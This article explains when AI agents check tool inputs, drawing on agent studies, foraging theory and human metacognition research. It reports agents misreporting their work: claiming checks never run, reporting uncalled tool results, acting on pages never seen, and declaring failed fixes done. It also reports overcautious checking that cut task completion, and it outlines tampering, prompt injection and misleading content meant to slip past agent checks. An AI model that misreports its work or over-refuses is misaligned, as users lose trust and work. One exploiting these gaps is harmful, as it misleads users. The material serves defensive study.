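# When AI agents check their inputs, and how attackers can keep them from checking

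## What does it mean for an AI agent to check an input?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by using tools to search the web, open files, query databases and run code. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Much of what an agent tells its user therefore depends on material that the agent did not produce and that may be wrong. The agent could often check this material by reopening a file, repeating a query or consulting a second source. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents frequently skip this step, especially when the faulty material looks normal, which gives anyone who wants to mislead an agent a reason to make false material look normal.

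### How material reaches an agent

The model receives a goal and writes a request for a tool, say a database query. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and adds the result, called a tool return, to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing more. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that this design leaves a single model to pick the strategy, choose each action and judge whether the result is good enough. A document that the agent opens for itself is also a tool return, because it comes from a file-reading tool.

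*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single stream of text that includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Only tags mark where each part came from. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle tool calls*, the interface to Claude puts what a tool returns in its own block, inside a message labelled as the user's.

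These tags don't reliably predict which source a model will attribute a passage to. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect that attribution from the model's internal activity. When they put a whole conversation under user tags, passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, the same as under the correct tags.

Even if the model correctly reads a tag that identifies a table as database output, it can't tell from the tag whether the table is complete or whether anyone has edited the database. Error flags have a similar limit. In Anthropic's interface, the developer's own code sets the flag, so if that code misses a failure, the result looks like a success to the model.

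### Three versions of a revenue report

Suppose a company asks an agent for last year's total revenue and points it to a sales report of 1,200 rows. In version (a), the report is missing, and the file tool returns an error. In version (b), the report is garbled, with symbols where the amounts should be. In version (c), the report opens normally and every row in it is genuine, but nine rows with large orders are gone.

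Versions (a) and (b) each contain an anomaly cue, which is a feature of an input that suggests something is wrong. Version (c) contains no cue for a reader who has only the report, because the remaining 1,191 rows add up to an ordinary-looking number. A cue appears only when the reader has something to compare the report with, such as a stated row count, a gap in the invoice numbers or the previous year's figure.

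Mathematics often gives an agent a rule to check an input against. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) describes an agent that asked a tool to solve a quadratic equation and got back only one root. The agent looked for a second because quadratics typically have two. No similar rule determines how many sales a company made, so an agent can't check a sales figure this way.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a real case like version (c). Kaynar and colleagues gave agents multi-step tasks on real files and databases and made one tool fail in each run. In one run, a truncated read returned only half of the rows, and the agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. Across four models, agents asserted wrong or unsupported values in 11.1% of runs where the tool reported the target as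 not found, 16.4% where its output was malformed, and 38.3% where it returned plausible partial data. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it.

In version (a), an error message is a much stronger cue that something is missing than a blank page returned as a success. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compares returns marked as errors with returns marked "ok" that held no usable value. Agents invented a value in at most 1.2% of cases after a marked error, but in 3.5% to 46.5% of cases after an unusable return marked "ok", depending on the kind of failure and the prompt.

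### What counts as a check

An input check is extra work an agent does to find out whether something it has received is correct. A check trigger is whatever leads the agent to start a check. (The term is unrelated to the hidden trigger words that make a deliberately backdoored model misbehave.) An anomaly cue can be a check trigger, and so can a line in the prompt or software that requires a check every time. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi read transcripts, they counted an action as a check if it repeated the disputed computation, tested the result by a different method, or called a dedicated verifier.

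Checking an input is different from reviewing one's own finished work. An agent can add the 1,191 rows of version (c) again without error and still get the wrong total.

Models also respond differently to errors in their own reasoning than to errors in outside input. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) presented a byte-identical wrong statement either as part of the model's own reasoning or as a message from outside, and asked the model to audit it. The most effective outside label raised the share of runs in which the model openly rejected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject. The most effective label was not always the tool label. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the statement when it was labeled as the model's own thought, but rejected it in 3.3% of runs when it was labeled as a tool return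 and in 86.7% when it was labeled as an entry from stored memory. Findings about self-correction therefore need separate testing before they are applied to input checks.

A model can write "I verified the total" without having verified anything. *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, a blog post on tianpan.co, proposes testing any such line in a log by asking who wrote it. The line is evidence of a check if the surrounding software ran a query and recorded the result, but not if the model wrote the line itself.

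In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without having executed any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because some models wrote the tool request and the final answer in one response, and the software accepted the answer before running the request. The rates therefore reflect that set-up as much as the models.

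Other cases come from more realistic settings:

- In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent on a booking task claimed to see a reservation page while the browser still showed the payment page. It then created real calendar events from details it had never observed.
- *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) covers ten code fixes that agents in a live system had declared done. Four of them failed a mechanical re-check. Ten is a very small sample.

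A check need not involve a tool, however. The agent that factored its quadratic by hand worked through the problem in steps that we can read. Reasoning alone can't check the revenue report, because it can't recover the nine missing rows. Afoud and Wu set a stricter standard, reserving the word "verification" for a verdict that comes from a separate component and that the controlling software enforces. As we use the term here, the agent can perform an input check itself, and it can ignore what it finds.

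### From cue to warning

An input check protects the user only if six things happen: a cue is present, the agent notices it, the agent starts a check, the check finds the fault, the agent corrects its answer, and the agent warns the user. An early paper, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), made similar distinctions. It used a deliberately broken calculator to study "silent" tool errors, and separated detecting a failure from locating its source and from planning a recovery. Later experiments show failures at each of the six steps.

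In version (c), the chain fails at the first step because there is no cue to notice. An agent can also miss a cue that a careful reader would find. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into multi-step tasks and had another model judge, from what the agent wrote next, whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The agent did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. This measure of noticing counts only visible reactions, so an agent that registered a fault but wrote nothing about it is counted as having missed it.

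An agent also has to start the check. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi gave agents the option of sending suspicious results to a reviewer. In 54 runs with a corrupted tool return, the agents called the reviewer seven times. They checked in some way, mostly without the reviewer, in 37 of those runs and reached the right answer in all 37. In the 17 runs without a check, they were right six times.

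A check can also run and find nothing. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied commercial data services that return zero rows, with no error, when a query uses a label they do not recognise. In 11 of the 94 runs that ended this way, agents retried with synonyms such as "infosec" and "cybersecurity", but none of the 11 got a result.

An agent can fail at the last two links even when its reasoning mentions a conflict. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer repeated a corrupted number from a code runner. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of those runs for one model and 96.0% for the other, and it contained the correct value in well over half. Across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on corrupted search or code results included a warning to the user. An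 agent can give such a warning even when it cannot correct the error. If it cannot recover the nine missing rows, for example, it can still report that the total looks incomplete, which may be nearly as useful to the company.

### Measuring trust and distrust

Yang and colleagues use two measures of misplaced trust. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent repeats corrupted content in its final answer, out of those in which it received that content. A high adoption rate does not by itself show misplaced trust, because people give agents tools to supply what the model does not know. The override rate therefore counts adoption only on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored search results. When web search returned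 plausible false values, the average adoption rate was 68.0% and the average override rate was 56.4%. Only the adoption rate makes sense for the revenue report, since no model knows the company's sales beforehand.

An agent could bring both rates to zero by rejecting everything, but it would then be useless, because it would refuse to total the intact report as well as the damaged one. A third measure, false distrust, is therefore needed to track how often an agent flags or rejects a correct input. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made every agent review its solution before submitting, false distrust was 3.2% (one case in 31) for each of two models.

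Even a rate that low matters when bad inputs are rare. Suppose five reports in 1,000 are faulty and an agent catches all five. If it also flags 3.2% of the 995 good ones, or about 32, roughly six of every seven alarms are false, and a user who sees mostly false alarms will soon stop reading them. Distrust can also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues told agents to compare search results with what they already knew. Across six models, the agents adopted false values less often (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

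### Accidents, tampering and hidden instructions

Partial tampering means changing or removing a small part of an input while the rest stays genuine and the whole looks normal. Version (c), the sales report missing nine rows, is a case of it if somebody deleted the rows on purpose. A failed export could also leave the report nine rows short, but then nobody would have chosen which rows to remove.

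The faults in the experiments above were mostly closer to accidents than to attacks. The researchers injected faults by fixed rules or prepared false values in advance, and the services in *SilentProbe* failed on their own. No attacker watched the agent and adjusted. We can infer fairly safely that agents catch deliberate tampering less often than these injected faults. Kraishan's software shifted numbers by 20 to 60 percent without regard to whether the change would be noticeable, and some results were absurd, such as a fuel level above the capacity of the tank. An attacker would avoid those. In the experiment by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, the corruption also vanished on a second call, so an agent that repeated its request got the true value. If an attacker had edited the file itself, a second reading would return the same false value.

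Attackers can also use prompt injection, where text hidden in a document tells the agent to do something, such as send a file to an outside address. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test suite for agents, lists this separately from false claims, because an agent passes the first test by not obeying the text and the second by not believing it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses its title as the term for the second kind, which misleads an agent with false or slanted information and no hidden instruction. A filter that looks for commands could catch a travel site's order to ignore cheaper competitors, but not a site's false promise of a 90% refund. Version (c) of the revenue report is even harder for a filter to catch, because every row left in it is true.

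## When is a check worth its cost?

An agent that checked everything it read would sometimes catch a report like version (c), for example by querying the sales database for the number of rows the report should have. It would also spend time and money checking many reports with nothing wrong in them. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the input is to be wrong, how much damage an unnoticed error would do, and how much time and money the check takes. Biologists worked out the mathematics of a similar trade-off for animals looking for food, and researchers in human-computer interaction later applied it to people looking for information.

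### How long a forager should stay

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes separated by open ground. A bird picks the easy berries first, so it gains less per minute the longer it stays, but it eats nothing while it travels to the next bush. In 1976, the biologist Eric Charnov showed with his marginal value theorem that a forager does best to leave a patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

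Suppose all patches are alike. If a forager gains g(t) food from t minutes in a patch and takes T minutes to travel between patches, its overall rate is g(t) / (T + t). This rate is highest if the forager leaves when g′(t), its current rate of gain in the patch, equals g(t) / (T + t). For example, suppose a bird can pick 10√t berries from a bush in t minutes and the next bush is four minutes away. The bird should leave after four minutes. By then it has 20 berries from eight minutes of travel and picking, an average of 2.5 a minute, and its picking rate has just dropped to 2.5. If the bushes are nine minutes apart, it should stay for nine minutes, because the trip to the next bush takes longer.

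In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) applied this theory to people searching through documents. Their example was Scatter/Gather, a program that sorts a large collection into clusters of similar documents. They treated each cluster as a patch, in which the user scans titles and keeps the relevant ones. When the titles are in no particular order, the user finds relevant ones at a steady rate. If the program listed the most promising titles first, the user would find most of the relevant ones early and would do best to leave each cluster sooner.

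They also borrowed a model of diet, which covers what a forager should pick up. An item belongs in the diet only if it yields at least as much per minute as the forager gets on average from everything better. For example, if reading junk mail is a poor use of time, it remains so however much of it arrives. Checking also takes an agent's time, so whether a check is worthwhile depends on what other work the agent could do instead.

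A searcher usually has to judge a source before opening it. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, analysed how people do this using nearby cues, such as the wording of a link. Information scent is the imperfect impression of a source's value that these cues give. An anomaly cue can similarly help an agent decide whether to check an input, because it suggests that a check may find something.

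### A threshold for checking

Let p be the probability that an input is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the fault if there is one, L the loss avoided when it does, and c the cost of the check. Checking a wrong input saves L with probability d, and checking a correct input saves nothing. The expected saving is therefore p × d × L, and the agent should check when

p × d × L > c, or equivalently when p > c / (d × L).

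Suppose 2% of sales reports contain an error, a check catches 80% of these errors, an undetected error costs the company $500, and a check costs $5. Checking a report saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, which is $3 more than the check costs. Checking is worth its cost as long as more than 5 / (0.8 × 500) = 1.25% of reports contain an error.

The value of d depends on the kind of check. Reopening a file that somebody has edited has a d of zero, so it doesn't help even a very suspicious agent. Comparing the file with the database it came from might have a d close to one. The rule also assumes that the agent acts on any problem it finds. If it corrected its answer or warned the user only half the time it found one, the expected saving would drop to $4, which is less than the check costs.

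A cue matters because it changes p. Suppose now that only 1% of reports are wrong, which is below the threshold, and garbled text appears in 30% of wrong reports and 1% of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, a garbled report has a 23% chance of being wrong, so the agent should check it. A report without garbled text has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, so the agent should use it without checking. An agent that applied the rule perfectly would therefore accept version (c), since nothing in that report raises p. Its estimate of p would be inaccurate only if tampered reports were more common than it assumed, or less likely to look garbled than accidentally damaged ones.

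### The cost of false alarms

A check can also make an agent reject a correct input. If this happens with probability f and costs F each time, the agent should check when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

We can use the 3.2% false distrust that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi measured as f, although their sample of mathematics problems was small. If a false alarm costs $50 of an employee's time, false alarms add about $1.57 to the average cost of a check, and the threshold for p rises from 1.25% to 1.64%. If a false alarm costs $100, they add $3.14. At p = 2%, the check then costs $8.14 on average and saves $8, so it is no longer worth its cost.

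*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, reaches a similar conclusion from data. Checking with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, where errors are common or where a person reviews the flagged entries afterwards. Cost narrows the range further. A single model call costs cents per citation, about a hundred times as much as a rule-based tool, and letting the model use tools multiplies the cost by another 2.2 to 4.4. One rule-based tool performed comparably to the tool-using models without calling a language model. In our example, a check that cost 5 cents instead of $5 and found as many faults would be worth running at any p above 0.0125%, if it raised no false alarms. Comparing a row count with a database costs about that much.

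### When the stakes are too high for a check

Under the simple rule, the case for checking grows without limit as L grows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that this can be wrong when an agent can decline to act. They study agents that rely on memories from earlier sessions, such as one that stored a shipping address sixty days ago and must decide whether to confirm it before sending a parcel. For routine printed documents, confirming the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake, but for a valuable item, the agent should confirm it first. The memory is identical in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can give the right answer in both.

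Some illustrative numbers show what their result implies. Say there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, a check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs $10. The expected costs are then:

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship unchecked | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $2 | $10 | Ship |
| $100 | $10 | $3.80 | $10 | Check |
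| $1,000 | $100 | $11 | $10 | Decline |

When the loss is $10, the check is useless because the agent would ship whatever the result. Even if the check indicates that the address is wrong, the chance of error rises only to 50%, and the expected loss of $5 is still less than the $10 cost of declining.

When the loss is $1,000, a check that confirms the address still leaves a 1.2% chance that it is wrong, for an expected loss of about $12. The agent should decline even then, so it should skip the $1 check. With these numbers, checking is the best choice for losses between about $31 and $720. A perfectly reliable check that cost less than $9 would remain worth buying however large the loss.

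Both ends of the table follow from Ronald Howard's 1966 principle that information has value only if it can change a decision. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent would never check anything if it used the natural-seeming method of scoring each check by how much it will lower the expected loss of the planned action. Before a check runs, the possible good news and bad news average out to the present estimate, so the expected loss of a fixed action doesn't change. Every check would therefore score zero minus its cost.

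They built their rule into AMV-Guard, software that reviews an agent's planned actions before the agent executes them. For each action with outside consequences, it lists the remembered facts that the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and runs a check if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. When they varied only the size of the loss, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

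On ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change settings, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither policy let through a harmful action in the cases the software could evaluate. A policy of checking everything let through harmful actions in 23.7% of those cases, in a test that included unreliable checks and facts that no check could confirm. However, AMV-Guard's caution meant that an approved action went ahead in only 44.2% of cases.

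Checking everything did worse still on AppWorld, another simulated environment. It reduced harmful actions from 19.0% to 6.3% of cases but cut the share of tasks completed from 35.5% to 11.0%. AMV-Guard completed 28.0% of tasks and let through harmful actions in 7.9% of cases.

An agent that judges checks one at a time can stop too early, because two checks can be valuable together even if neither is useful alone. For instance, the agent may need both to be confident enough to act. When Wang and colleagues let AMV-Guard look two checks ahead instead of one, the share of safe actions that it allowed rose from 17% to 100%.

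The software also needs a usable estimate of p, and a model's own confidence is a poor estimate. In these experiments, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical correction fitted to known cases reduced the gap to 0.08. Those cases came from simulated changes to the world, such as facts going out of date. The correction may not hold for memories that an attacker has edited, because the attacker can choose entries that look recent and well supported.

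### Stopping when the question seems answered

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a cost rule to the search for information itself, using it to decide how many tools to give an agent at the start of a task. After other software ranks the tools by relevance, the simplest version of the rule adds the next tool if its expected contribution per unit of cost exceeds a set threshold. Suppose one tool contributes 0.6 at a cost of 6, another contributes 0.3 at a cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.2. The agent should get only the second tool, although the first is more useful. In live tests on simulated retail customer service, the paper's trained version of this approach cut the number of information-reading tools from 7 to 4.4, while the agents completed about as many tasks.

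This saves money, but it treats confirmation as waste, because in their main model any tool beyond the required set adds cost and no value. A second database that could expose the nine missing rows would count as an unnecessary expense unless the task definition listed it as required. The software also chooses all its tools before running any of them, so it can't add another after seeing an odd result.

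de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe a similar rule in a working system at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. Its agent searches regulatory filings in short excerpts and opens a full document only when the expected gain in evidence outweighs the added delay and cost. They compare this to a forager that has found a rich patch and settles in to exploit it.

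*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies foraging to very long documents. Its agent keeps a short list of established facts, each with a pointer to its place in the text, and repeatedly prompts the model to identify what is still missing. The agent stops reading when the model identifies no remaining gap.

Both systems weigh how much relevant information the agent still needs, which is a different quantity from p. A sales report with nine rows removed still supplies a total, so an agent that stops once it has an answer would stop there. The pointer beside the total would lead to a real passage in a tampered file.

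### When the check itself may be faulty

So far the agent has known how reliable its checks are. Anand and Singh (2026) drop that assumption in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. They model a chain of agents, each passing its work to the next. At every step, an agent makes a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited error with probability r. If m is the share of corrupted work at one step, the share at the next is g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m. Without checks, even a small error rate eventually corrupts all the work. With checks, the corrupted share settles at about 6% when g = 5% and r = 80%.

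To choose between two checks, they compare the extra cost of the better one with the extra errors it catches. Return to the sales reports, where a $5 check finds 80% of faults and saves $8 on average. Suppose an $8 check finds 95% and saves $9.50. The dearer check also pays for itself, but the agent would spend an extra $3 to save an extra $1.50, so it should buy the cheaper one. This is the same reasoning as Charnov's: what counts is the return on the last bit of effort, and a good average return can hide a poor one. (Anand and Singh also multiply the saving by 1 − g, because a new error can spoil work even after a check has caught the old one.)

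In their model, the check that takes fewer resources uses a tool that may degrade unnoticed. The only evidence is a noisy warning signal, which appears more often when the tool has degraded. In the simplest case, if this check is ever worthwhile, the agent should use it while degradation seems unlikely and switch to a fixed alternative once the estimated probability of degradation passes a threshold. That alternative can be no check at all, if the more robust check would take more resources than preventing the errors is worth.

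Adapting to a warning signal helps only if the signal indicates whether the tool is working. In simulations with equal spending, adapting brought no gain when the signal was equally common with a working tool and a degraded one. Adapting would plausibly also fail to help against tampering that leaves an input looking normal, since correct and tampered inputs would give the same signals.

That last step is an inference that the model can't support. Anand and Singh exclude adversarial signals. They also exclude partly wrong work, because each unit in their model is either corrupted or not. Version (c) is partly wrong, and an attacker who made it would have chosen its signals. Anand and Singh's main experiments are also purely synthetic, so they test the mathematics but not how real agents behave.

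### What a forager can learn and an agent cannot

A foraging animal can tell how well it is doing by counting what it has eaten, so it doesn't need to know the habitat's average yield beforehand. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, a psychology paper, points out that in laboratory foraging tasks nobody tells the forager what its time is worth, so it has to learn this from experience and keep updating its estimate.

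An agent that misses a tampered input usually doesn't find out, because the task ends just as it would have with a correct input. The less it checks, therefore, the more it underestimates p. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are wrong. An agent that checks every report and catches 80% of the faults will find 16 and estimate p at 1.6%. If it checks only the reports with an anomaly cue, and five of the 20 wrong ones have one, it will find four. If it then assumes that the other reports were correct, it will estimate p at 0.4%, below the 1.25% threshold, and conclude that ordinary-looking reports aren't worth checking.

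The agent also has no direct experience of L, because the loss falls on the user, often after the agent has finished. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must set the loss by hand when the environment gives no signal of it, and that a wrong value shifts the boundary between acting and declining without warning. Unlike a berry bush, which doesn't respond to the bird's strategy, an attacker can study an agent's habits and work to keep its estimate of p low.

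### Do agents follow such a rule?

None of these studies shows agents using a cost rule on their own to decide when to check their inputs. The formulas are a standard for judging what agents do, and models departed from it in the closest experiment, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). It gave models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping the test was best in the other 32. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have had no value even if they had been free. They also skipped tests that were worth paying for.

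In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. These scenarios concern collaborators of uncertain reliability, and none of these results involves a tampered document, so they don't measure how often agents over-check or under-check their inputs. But they show that a model can test too much in one situation and too little in another, which a general instruction to be more careful would not fix.

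Models can apply a threshold consistently in other decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that would pay off only if they completed a task. All of the models quite consistently accepted a contract when they estimated their chance of success above a certain level and refused it otherwise. But an agent could apply the 1.25% threshold consistently and still accept every tampered report if it wrongly put p at 0.4%.

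Experiments with injected faults are also hard to interpret. Agents react more often to error messages than to plausible wrong values. An agent that weighs p, the probability of a fault, should do this, because an error message is strong evidence of a fault. But an agent that had only learned to retry after errors would behave the same way. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to keep the cue fixed and vary the stakes or the effort a check takes.

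*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) comes nearer to that design. In one of its tasks, a model looks for a prize in a set of bags. It can guess at once or use a turn to look into a bag, and each turn shrinks the prize by a fixed factor. If exactly one of two bags holds the prize and the likelier one has a 60% chance, looking first is better only when the prize keeps more than 60% of its value after a turn. The method puts each bag's probability in the prompt. In a separate coding task, the paper describes a model that weighed its uncertainty about a file's format against the relative costs of a test and a full run before deciding whether to verify. A model can reason about the trade-off when it has figures to work with, but a sales report arrives without a stated probability that someone has tampered with it.

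## What makes people double-check, and what slips past them?

People rarely know the probability that a document is wrong, yet they double-check some things and not others. Psychologists have studied how people make this choice, mostly in experiments on memory and reasoning. Their work helps explain why people double-check an error message but not a plausible number. However, few of their findings have been tested directly in language models.

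### Monitoring and control

This research is about metacognition, which Koriat (2015), in *Metacognition*, defines as knowing about knowing, or thinking about thinking. Much of it builds on Nelson and Narens (1990), whose *Metamemory* divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a word or adding up a column of figures. The meta-level keeps a simplified model of how that work is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control sends back commands to start, continue or stop the work. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone gives the meta-level no information about the object level.

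In this account, a student learning vocabulary sets a standard of mastery, studies a word, judges how well they know it, and moves on once the judgement reaches the standard. When they stop therefore depends on how well they think they know the word, which may differ from how well they actually know it. In an experiment that Nelson and Leonesio published in 1988, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled only 49% of the items. One likely reason is that a word still in short-term memory is easy to recall, even if it will soon be forgotten. In early results that Nelson and Narens mention, people predicted their later recall better if they waited a little before judging.

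An accountant who totals the sales report in version (c) has the same difficulty. Control can respond only to what monitoring picks up, and monitoring picks up nothing here because adding 1,191 genuine rows feels just like adding 1,200.

### The feeling of rightness

People can't directly observe whether an answer is correct, so they infer it from indirect cues. Koriat argued this about judgements of learning in 1997, and *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) extends the argument to reasoning. These judgements are only as reliable as the cues. One of the most common cues is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. In one experiment the paper reviews, people saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution. They judged the solution correct more often if it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than if it appeared after 150 or 300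 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct. People also expect the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, although it is harder to solve.

Thompson and her colleagues studied how such cues affect the decision to think again. They asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. In a well-known problem that prompts a quick first answer, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. When the feeling of rightness, or the confidence that comes with a first answer, is strong, people spend less time reconsidering and change their answer less often than when it is weak.

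*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) separated the speed of answering from the ease of reading. Faster answers felt more right, and this feeling predicted how long people then spent reconsidering. Ease of reading had no effect on this feeling in five experiments. People spent more time on problems that were hard to read, but the extra time didn't lead them to change their answers. In two further experiments, hard-to-read text improved accuracy only among people of high cognitive ability.

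The feeling of rightness doesn't always determine what people do next. *Wang and Thompson explore meta-cognitive judgments and models*, a summary of a study of logic problems, reports that people answered one type of problem faster and felt more certain of the answers, but that their choices about whether to answer again did not show the same difference. People can also check too much. Ackerman and Thompson cite evidence that people often keep gathering information when they already have enough, even if it is useless and they must pay for it.

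Relying on fluency is usually sensible because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, ease of processing often goes with correct recall and perception. Fluency becomes a poor guide when something other than correctness makes an answer come easily, as good formatting can do for a false table.

### The Moses illusion

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 80% answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and had been told to say "wrong" if a question contained an error. Fewer people miss the error when the wrong word is less similar to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of a question that calls Snoopy, the dog from the comic strip *Peanuts*, a cat. Many readers miss this, but more of them notice if the question calls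 him a mouse.

The leading explanation, which Reder and Kusbit set out in 1991, is partial matching. Readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if the match is close enough. Moses is close enough because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received orders from God and appears in a famous story about water.

Experiments count against three rival explanations. People miss errors even after agreeing to report them, which is hard to explain if they notice the error and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. Erickson and Mattson had people read the questions aloud, so they probably weren't skimming over the name. Reder and Kusbit found that the illusion persisted when people had studied the correct facts shortly before, so a failure to recall Noah probably isn't the cause either. Attention does matter, since Brédart and Modolo found in 1988 that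 people caught the error more often when the sentence stressed the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark." This is compatible with partial matching, because a reader may demand a closer match for the part of a sentence that seems important.

People may also miss more errors when text is easy to read. In a small 2008 experiment by Song and Schwarz, 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a clear font, compared with 53% when the font was hard to read. But Thompson and colleagues found no general gain in accuracy from hard-to-read text, so the effect of fonts remains doubtful.

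Partial tampering resembles the Moses question in that one element is wrong, the rest is genuine, and the task draws attention elsewhere. The parallel is closest when the reader already knows the right answer, as with the models that knew Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth but switched to Albert II after a doctored search. It is weaker for the revenue report, because the reader has no memory of the nine missing rows to compare with. The resemblance doesn't show that the same process is at work in both.

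### Choice blindness

People can also overlook a change to something they decided moments before, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, showed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

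*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test with text. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better of each pair and explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. The participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One person had picked a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

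The page no longer showed the two responses side by side, so people could compare them only from memory. People sometimes reported no swap but gave an explanation that matched their original choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it. Wu also found that even people who described the swaps in a later questionnaire had missed most of them during the task.

### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

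Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, helps to explain such results. It separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer raises an alarm. Suppose each sales report gives a reader some amount of suspicion. Correct reports score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the reader's sensitivity, written d′ (unrelated to the d in the formula for checking). The criterion is the score above which the reader flags a report. If a false alarm costs F and a missed fault costs L, and a share p of reports is wrong, the criterion that costs least on average is

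d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pL)].

The table gives the results when F and L are equal.

| Wrong reports | Best criterion | Wrong reports missed | Correct reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reader's sensitivity is the same in every row. As faults become rarer, more of the high scores come from correct reports, so the reader needs stronger suspicion before flagging a report. The reader needs less suspicion when missing a fault would do more harm. If only 1% of reports are wrong but a missed fault does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 1.0.

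In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity had shifted people's criterion for reporting a target but had not changed their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed. Brief retraining with frequent targets and feedback after each image worked. An agent that misses a tampered report usually gets no such feedback.

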